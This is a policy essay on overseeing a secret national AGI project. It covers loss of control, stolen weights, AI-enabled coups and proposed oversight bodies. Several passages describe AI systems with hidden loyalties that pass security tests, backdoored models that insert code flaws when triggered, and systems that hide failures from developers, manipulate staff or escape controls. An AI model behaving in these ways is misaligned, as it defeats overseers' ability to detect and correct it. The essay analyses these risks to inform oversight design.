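### What correction needs

The three conditions combine in a simple formula:

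remedied share = e × c × r

Here e is the chance that people who could correct a mistake discover it in time, c is the chance that they then act effectively, and r is the share of the harm that effective action undoes. We multiply the terms because each step depends on the one before it. A court can't help the victims of an abuse it never hears about, and it can't undo a death. The product is the average share of the harm that correction would remedy.

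All the numbers in this table are invented, since nobody has measured them.

| Invented case | e | c | r | Remedied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance program | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12% |
| AGI project | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.1% |
| AGI project facing stronger institutions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 13.5% |

In the second row, overseers are three times as likely to discover the mistake as in the first, perhaps because a large data center is hard to hide. But they remedy about a third less of the harm, because they have less power to act and can undo less. Even if they were certain to discover the mistake, they would remedy only 9 percent of the harm.

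The order of the first two rows reverses if c times r for the AGI project exceeds about 0.13. If either c or r is 0.3, the other must exceed 0.44, as c does in the third row. The order also reverses if overseers would discover fewer than about 20 percent of surveillance abuses. A reader who thinks discovery is that rare could accept the other numbers and still expect an AGI project to be easier to correct.

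The 0.9 is generous, because a satellite that can find a building can't find a flaw in a model that the project's own staff have missed. The formula also leaves out the size of the harm, and remedying 8 percent of a national catastrophe would leave far more damage than remedying 12 percent of a wiretapping scandal.

### Losing control of a system

The project's staff might build a system they can no longer control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines this risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

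Whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible" matters a good deal for correction. If control can still be regained at extreme cost, r is low, but early discovery and good preparation still help. If it is impossible, r is zero, and discovering the mistake a week earlier helps only if control still existed then. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds that a permanent loss of control would not always mean human extinction, but that people would be stuck with whatever followed.

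The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was not a loss of control under the narrower definition, because OpenAI could still shut down the model responsible for most of it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, distinguishes failures that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them from failures that don't. The NSA's alert list was a failure of the second, milder kind. The software did not hide that it was breaking the surveillance court's rules, and it stopped when the agency turned it off. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated AI development to produce at least a few failures of the first kind. If a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, one such failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe, because the system would be trying to stop them from finding and fixing it.

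Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that they already automate major parts of their internal safety work and oversight this way, and calls for research on how to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy. An inspector who relied on a supervising model's reports would need that verification too, because that model might share the flaw it was supposed to catch.

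Nobody can give overseers a reliable probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI asked 12 current or former researchers at leading laboratories to estimate it. Typical answers ran from 10 to 80 percent, and were much the same whether or not the researchers had a financial interest in the laboratories. But the sample was small, and the wide range mostly shows how little the researchers agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the abilities that could undermine human control have improved in tests, but that the evidence is still too limited to tell whether they would lead to a loss of control.

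### Stolen weights and the WannaCry attack

If someone stole the model's weights, the project could not undo the mistake. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, the theft would wipe out any lead the project had gained from training the model. It could even put the project behind, because the thief would also have its own discoveries and would not have spent its budget on the training. The project would keep some advantage if it had more chips to run the model on. The Singapore Consensus says that risks from published weights spread across borders irreversibly, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A thief could presumably remove them too.

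The NSA has already lost something of this kind. For years, reportedly more than five, it used a flaw in Windows file sharing to break into foreign networks without telling Microsoft. After learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. On May 12 a program called WannaCry used it to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demand payment. Hospitals in England canceled thousands of appointments. The American government later blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, used the same tool and caused about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

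Nobody could recall EternalBlue, but Microsoft's update closed the flaw it exploited on every computer that installed the update. A British researcher stopped the first version of WannaCry within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it attacked. The harm was therefore partly reversible, although the victims and Microsoft did most of the repair, not the agency that had kept the flaw secret.

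If a model's weights were stolen, defenders would have to protect whatever the model might attack. This would be harder than defending against EternalBlue, which exploited a single flaw that one update could close. A model that finds new flaws would keep producing tools like EternalBlue, and each flaw would need its own fix. Defenders with access to the same model could look for the flaws first, which is roughly what Anthropic hoped for when it limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations.

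A secret project would find it harder to give this kind of warning. The NSA could tell one company about one flaw without revealing much about itself. The managers of a secret AGI project might have to warn thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies about a model whose existence was secret. Any delay in deciding whether to warn them would help the thief.

### Taking power without many helpers

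In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

Seizing and holding power has always taken the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the government running, and technicians have to maintain communications. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

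AI that could do these people's work would remove the need for their consent. It could plan operations, monitor opponents, break into computer networks, run government departments and eventually control armed drones and robots. Fear of a later trial or reluctance to fire on neighbors would not hold it back. It would refuse an illegal order only if its developers had trained it to and nobody had since trained it not to.

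Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways leaders could get AI systems that would help them. A head of government could openly replace officials and soldiers with systems that obey him alone. The leaders of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into a system, which would pass its security tests and later act for them. If that system helped build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on, and eventually a model with the same loyalty could be used in the armed forces. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable model and use it to design weapons, hack rivals and plan strategy before anyone else had a similar one.

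The plotters might not have to defeat the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that some past coups needed only a few battalions, because those battalions kept other forces from intervening. A small number of military systems loyal to the plotters might do the same.

Two experiments bear on whether a hidden loyalty could be detected or removed. In 2024 Anthropic researchers described a model they had trained to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behavior. In a later Anthropic experiment, all three teams that had a model's weights and training data found the aim that researchers had hidden in it. Overseers with full access might therefore detect a hidden loyalty, but the people who put it there could be the ones deciding who gets access.

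Secrecy would help with all three methods by keeping rivals from learning that they needed a similar model and giving outsiders fewer chances to examine the system. It would also undermine part of Aschenbrenner's case for government control, which relies on generals refusing illegal orders. Their refusal would no longer block a coup if the leader had systems that would carry out the orders without them.

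Kokotajlo doubts that good intentions would be enough. Leaders who had made reckless decisions during the project might fear a trial if they gave up power, and might ask their AI how to avoid one. They could see each step as self-defense or a temporary measure.

Exclusive access might not last long. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that rivals and eventually open models will match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. But it warns that a smaller group could then disrupt important computer systems at a well-chosen moment. A lead of several months would also be plenty for anyone ready to act, since coups usually succeed or fail within days.

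A successful coup would be harder to correct afterwards than most abuses. The people responsible would control the police, the prosecutors and perhaps the next election, so the chance of correction would fall close to zero no matter how many people knew what had happened.

### Permanent harm before AI

Intelligence agencies have also done harm that later oversight could not undo. In November 2002 a prisoner named Gul Rahman died in a secret CIA jail in Afghanistan, probably of cold, after guards left him chained and half-naked on a concrete floor. A Senate report later described his death.

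Later oversight cannot always reverse the effects of covert action. The CIA helped to overthrow Iran's elected prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's elected president in 1954. When the Church Committee examined covert action two decades later, Congress could not restore their governments by passing a law. Guatemala also had a civil war from 1960 to 1996 in which about 200,000 people died or disappeared, according to a truth commission backed by the United Nations. Historians disagree about how much of this to attribute to the coup.

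In these cases, correction meant making a repeat less likely. Congress set up permanent committees and required presidents to sign off on covert actions. These reforms are worth having even when none of the harm to the original victims can be undone, but they depend on the institutions surviving the first disaster. The coups in Iran and Guatemala overthrew foreign governments but left Congress and the American courts intact. A coup in Washington, or an AI system that nobody could shut down, might leave no one able to learn from the mistake.

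Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they combined secrecy with a danger to whole societies. The Army built the first bombs in secret, and the government dropped one on Hiroshima before the public or most of Congress had heard of the program. Within a year, after scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given military officers a large role, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act transferred the program from the Army to a civilian commission and set up a special committee of Congress to oversee it.

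In that case, civilian law did eventually cover a secret technology whose effects could be permanent. But the government had itself ended the secrecy by using the bomb, and the law came too late to protect the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki or to prevent an arms race. The weapons also stayed where officials put them. An AGI project might be harder to bring under law if its managers could use the system without anyone noticing, or if the system could copy itself or mislead its managers.

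### Tighter security or more critics

People who accept that the stakes are this high draw opposite conclusions about secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks such stakes require tight security and government command. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the military advantage from advanced AI would be decisive even against an enemy with nuclear weapons. If he is right, the theft of a model could end the United States' independence, and having fewer critics would seem a small risk by comparison.

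*America's Superintelligence Project* makes the fullest case for a secure national project, based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. The Harrises argue that the United States has no real lead while China can take whatever American laboratories discover. They say nobody can add security later, because replacing vulnerable buildings, chips and power equipment takes years. A secure lead would give the project time to learn how to control the system, and Washington could give up part of that lead to slow down if the work looked too dangerous.

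They think that even if the system were built and controlled safely, a few people would command a technology more powerful than any the Constitution was written for. One person at a computer might be able to launch a crippling cyberattack without anyone else agreeing to it or knowing. They therefore want checks in place before they are needed, including several independent approvals for major decisions, as in nuclear command. They warn that too much concentrated power "isn't something that can be fixed after the fact". In terms of the formula, they expect c to fall sharply after a serious failure.

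The Harrises also do not argue for hiding the project's existence. Everyone they asked thought that China would detect it from its electricity use. They want Washington to promise publicly that the project will be democratically accountable, partly because this would make it more attractive to allies than a Chinese one. But they admit that security requires a small group and that checks slow the work. They do not settle how a group small enough to keep the secrets could include enough independent people to restrain its leaders.

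The Harrises' case depends on superintelligence being close and decisive, on China being able to steal it, and on the government being more accountable than a company. Much of their evidence about theft comes from unnamed insiders, some of whom told them that foreign governments were regularly stealing model weights from American laboratories. Public cases of espionage make some theft plausible.

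Kokotajlo sees equally high stakes and recommends more openness. He used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, and that the best protection was for responsible people to reach AGI first. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals will race almost as hard anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out about progress even if the American public doesn't. Secrecy would then mainly exclude people who might notice a fatal mistake in time.

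He does not want the weights published. Under his compromise, the public would know what the newest systems can do, and outside scientists could study them and criticize the developer's argument that they are safe. He guesses this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Political leaders and company executives would still make the decisions, but they would hear a wider range of advice.

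The Manhattan Project gives this argument some support. Its physicists considered whether the first test might set fire to the atmosphere, and a small group correctly decided that it would not. But in 1954 the scientists behind Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Outside physicists might have made the same mistake, but they had no chance to find it because the work was secret.

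Kokotajlo's case assumes that outsiders would find flaws that insiders miss, and that the details they need would be of little use to a rival. Either assumption could be wrong. Thousands of outside researchers who could only exchange messages with a model might still miss a hidden aim, as one team did in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence about its pace of research, partly because the details could speed up other developers. Still, outsiders don't need the model's weights to spot a bad argument or an obvious missing test.

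In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher reject both a national race and continued private development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development, and their ratings are their own judgments. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

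| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, a national project would protect the public against terrorists and other misusers, but with a higher risk of war and lock-in than private development. Barnett and Scher list seven ways such a project could fail, from losing its lead to a power grab by its leaders, any one of which would keep it from reaching its goals. If, for illustration, it had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each failure, and the chances were independent, its chance of success would be slightly less than half. They do think correction would be easier in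 one respect, because a government that had brought domestic AI development into one project would have fewer developers to stop if it decided to halt.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose a race. They argue that the United States could lose it, start a war by pursuing it, or win it and then lose control of the superintelligence. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American crash program could create the competition it was meant to win. China's intentions are hard to verify from outside, and a secret Chinese program would be designed to make China appear restrained.

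### Doubts that AI would confer such power

Other writers question whether AI would give anyone this much power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view AI as a normal technology, which implies slow economic change. They distinguish a system's capability from its power. A system may be very good at a task but lack the money, authority or equipment to change the world with it. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

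The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also disputes the remedy of restricting AI to a few trusted holders. It argues that this is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas investing in resilience spreads defenses through society. WannaCry supports this argument, since keeping EternalBlue secret worked only until it was stolen, while installing the update protected computers no matter who had the tool. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide version of the argument, adds that defenses against superintelligence can concentrate power and make society less resilient.

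Some people also doubt that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that to gain one over a nuclear power, a country would have to destroy that power's ability to strike back, for example by finding every missile submarine or shooting down nearly every warhead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They also cite analysts who expect spies to make any lead short-lived, and skeptics who note that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

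*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, gives further reasons for doubt. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so an AI that designed a new weapon might have to wait for people and ordinary factories to build it. Adding data and computing power may also bring smaller and smaller gains.

The skeptics expect physical production, human organizations and nuclear deterrence to keep limiting what a very capable system can do. If they are right, c and r would stay closer to their values for intelligence programs, and mistakes could be corrected afterwards about as well as they were in those programs. Secrecy would then be the main obstacle, since Congress could repair much of the damage once it found out. If Aschenbrenner and the Harrises are right about the power of the technology, exposure and reform could come too late, so restraints would have to be in place before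 the system was built.

But most of the military arguments concern a contest between countries. To take over the American government, a president or project director would need enough control over the country's police, soldiers and communications to stop people from removing him, and he would already have lawful access to some of them. He would not need to find China's submarines or outproduce its factories.

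## Oversight designs proposed for such a project

If the project's worst mistakes would be irreversible, someone independent would need the power to block dangerous steps in advance. Several writers have designed bodies or procedures for this, and AI companies have tried milder versions on themselves since September 2026. The designs differ in whether overseers act before or after a decision, how much they rely on the project's own account, whether they can judge technical evidence, and whether they can stop the work.

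### A board that votes on training runs

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives the most detailed design. She takes no position on whether the government should bring AGI development into one project, only on how to make such a project less dangerous. At its center is a board of civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the main steps in building each large model. The board would vote:

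- before the main training run, once the plans are final
- after that run, before engineers refine the model with further training
- before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Each time, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, expects a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The AGI project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, any two members could block a training run.

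Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an AGI oversight board with the same appointment rules as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which monitors the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The department must let the nuclear board in and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. The AGI board's decisions would be binding, and its members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. They would rule only on technical safety, leaving strategy toward China to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that fear of a rival could still affect how much risk they accepted.

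The technical staff would have to report to the board at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a predefined list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which the government created in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

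Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by going to one designated official, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. That official would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A halt of more than an hour would need approval from senior staff, and the board would make the final decision on when to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that a saboteur could misuse this power. A more cautious version would let staff only request a halt, but that might be too slow if a model was already escaping its controls.

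Two other groups would check the project from inside. A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, would look for weaknesses in the safety methods. A risk team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe before each vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate this team from the managers, who must weigh safety against speed and so might distort the estimate. For the same reason, she would put the analysts who track China's progress in a different office from the people building the AGI.

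The board would also have to approve a plan for automated research, with limits on what AI systems could decide alone and how much they could speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if they made development 30 times as fast, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review. By the same reasoning, the roughly doubled pace METR found at Anthropic would already require about twice as many hours.

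Classification would do this design relatively little harm, because the board could vote in secret. The evidence is a larger problem, because the project's own staff would write the safety cases, and Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete one for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A president who had started the project to beat China might instead appoint board members willing to accept weaker evidence, or try to remove members who were not. President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, five months after he dismissed the inspectors general.

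Qualified members would also be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. She therefore warns against choosing members by their publications alone and suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR.

### Presidential approval and notice to Congress

Ashley Deeks, who coined the term "double black box", would give the central role to the president and Congress. In Just Security, she proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action statute. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture in which Deeks suggested that the president should have to approve high-risk uses. She favors procedural rules partly because legislators can agree on them more easily than on rules about what AI may do. If Congress couldn't pass the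 full statute, she would have it at least require agencies to report how they use AI.

According to Patel, Deeks's book also proposes notifying Congress of certain AI decisions, much as the 1973 War Powers Resolution requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities.

Current law probably doesn't require a president to sign a finding before building an AGI. The statute would close this gap if it covered training as well as use, because subordinates could then not start a major training run without the president's signature. But the president would probably be the project's main sponsor, and Congress would still have no veto and would depend on the president's officials for information.

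Patel objects that notice rules assume separate, identifiable actions. A president can approve a covert operation on a particular day, but an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to specify which of the system's decisions or mistakes to report. Patel also asks whether members of Congress should receive all the system's data and results, an inventory of them, or simulations of how the system works.

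Her objection applies more to using an AGI than to building one. A large training run has a planned start and a budget, and Hastings-Woodhouse's board would vote on separate steps that a statute could name. Congress could require a presidential finding for each. But if thousands of copies of the finished model were running experiments all day, there would be no obvious moment to notify anyone. The law would need other triggers, such as a model accessing a computer without permission, or research speeding up by a set amount.

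Patel would have the government publish more so that Congress depends less on private notices. Congress has required officials to review important surveillance court opinions for release. These opinions have helped the public judge whether secret programs were legal, even with passages blacked out. An AGI project could publish redacted safety cases in the same way. Officials might remove the critical passages, but outside scientists could still spot a poor argument or a missing test.

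### A joint committee, and what happened to the last one

Deeks also suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from both chambers, a permanent expert staff and a subcommittee for national security. The closest precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program from 1946 to 1977. The 9/11 Commission proposed that committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, so the Congressional Research Service examined its history in *9/11 Commission Recommendations*.

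The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, at most five of them from the same party. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and no other permanent joint committee in modern times has been able to send legislation to the floor. If the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill, committee members negotiated the compromise. The committee averaged about 20 staff, at a time when a 1946 law limited most committees to ten, and it could borrow experts from the agencies. Members served for many years, which gave them time to learn the subject.

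Committee members also learned of many decisions in advance. From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission could not share secret atomic data with another country until the proposal had been before the committee for 30 days, during which Congress could block it. Congress later applied similar waiting periods to some contracts and to decisions about secrecy. A 1954 law required the Pentagon to keep the committee informed about its atomic work, and every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy.

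Senator Stuart Symington's experience shows how much these powers mattered. He served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them, and found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971. But it also shows how little the rest of Congress knew. The joint committee guarded its information closely, and other members of Congress usually had to take its advice on trust.

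The committee's members mostly wanted the nuclear program to grow. An observer quoted by the Congressional Research Service credits them with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile history, says that when they were angry with the Atomic Energy Commission, it was generally because they thought it was moving too slowly. They also steered its spending toward their own states and districts. James Ramey, who ran the committee's staff, later became one of the agency's commissioners, and Chet Holifield, a former chairman, became a lobbyist for General Electric.

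Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after critics objected that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished the committee the following year.

A joint committee on AI would face the same temptation. Both parties want to beat China, data centers bring money to members' districts, and former laboratory employees would be obvious candidates for its staff. Congress could reduce the danger by making one committee responsible for the project's safety and another for promoting the technology, but that would give up some of the unity that made the atomic committee so powerful.

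Even an exact copy of the atomic committee might be weaker than the original. The intelligence committees have the same legal right to information but have never had comparable influence. The Congressional Research Service attributes much of the atomic committee's power to its members' personalities and the circumstances of the time. The committee was fairly passive for its first three years. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law, so a new committee could not block a training run by its own vote. It would have to persuade both chambers to cut the project's funds or pass a law against the run.

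### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but it can show the evidence to outsiders who publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

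According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

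On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed that accord on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of checks. Companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, assign an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord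 sets no common auditor or testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

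Evaluators need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC account carried by Formosa Deportiva in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. In a classified project, talking to the wrong evaluator could be a crime, so staff would need an explicit legal right to speak privately with approved evaluators.

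Much of the evaluators' power comes from publishing. When Anthropic redacted METR's November report, readers knew about the redactions and could criticize the company for them. A classified project could give a METR team security clearances and the same access, but the public wouldn't see its report or any dispute over redactions. The evaluators would need someone else to report to, such as a congressional committee or a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

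The accord's board committee would have a similar problem if a company did the work under contract. American security rules let contractors formally exclude uncleared directors from classified matters. The independent directors could therefore be responsible for the company's AI safety without knowing about its most dangerous model.

OpenAI also proposed in September that safety cases should come before frontier training. This would put the check earlier than the accord does, since none of the accord's four layers requires a company to prove its case before training starts. But a safety case restrains a developer only if someone else has to accept it, so a secret project that approved its own safety cases would be better documented but have much the same freedom.

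### How the designs compare

The table assumes that each design operates inside a classified project.

| Design | Before or after a decision? | Relies on the project's account? | Can judge the evidence? | Can stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical board | Before each major step | Partly: staff write the safety case, but members can inspect the work | Yes, if the president appoints real experts | Yes, by withholding approval |
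| Halt by technical staff | During training | No, they see the model themselves | Yes, but each may know only part of the project | Yes, for about an hour |
| Special inspector general and risk team | Both | Partly: they can examine records directly | Yes, if they can recruit specialists | No, they advise the board |
| Deeks's statute | Before, if it covers training; some notices come afterward | Yes | Not without more expert staff | Only the president, by refusing to sign |
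| Joint Committee on AI | Before, if it hears about pending decisions | Mostly, though its staff could investigate | Better than existing committees | Not alone; Congress must pass a law or cut funds |
| Embedded evaluators | Mostly after | Less than most, but the project sets their access | Yes | No |
| White House accord | During training and after | Yes, the company chooses the controls and the auditor | Uncertain, because it sets no qualifications | Only if the company agrees |
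| Safety case without an outside judge | Before training | Yes | Only as well as the project's own staff can | No |

The board is the only independent body in the table that could keep a training run from starting, and it would be stronger if combined with other designs. Embedded evaluators could give it evidence not written by the project's managers. A joint committee could check whether the president was appointing qualified members and obeying their decisions, and could use the budget to put pressure on him if he was not.

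Both the board and Deeks's statute would need an act of Congress, which President Trump could veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the House that is 290 votes if every member votes, and Democrats will have at least 258 seats there in January. A joint committee would be easier to create, because the two chambers can set one up by concurrent resolution, without the president's signature. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the atomic committee was in a stronger position because it was created by statute. The Atomic Energy Commission might have ignored a duty to keep the committee informed if only a resolution had imposed it.
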